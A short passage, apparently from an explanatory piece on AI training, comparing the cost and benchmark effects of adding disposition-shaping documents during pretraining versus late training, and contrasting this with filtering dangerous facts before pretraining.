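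Late training also takes much less compute. Pretraining one of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 processor-hours, and the extra billion tokens added about 0.2% to its training data. Both approaches lowered the average score across seven benchmarks, from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout pretraining and to 47% when they were added late. Tice and colleagues describe performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as largely unchanged, but in the late versions it dropped from 53% to 47%. With one run of each kind, it is hard to tell how much the documents contributed to these drops.

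A developer can therefore try to improve a disposition in an existing base model at modest expense, and start again if the attempt fails. Dangerous facts, by contrast, have to be filtered out before pretraining. This costs less than 1% of the training budget, but a developer who decides to do it afterwards has to pay for pretraining again.
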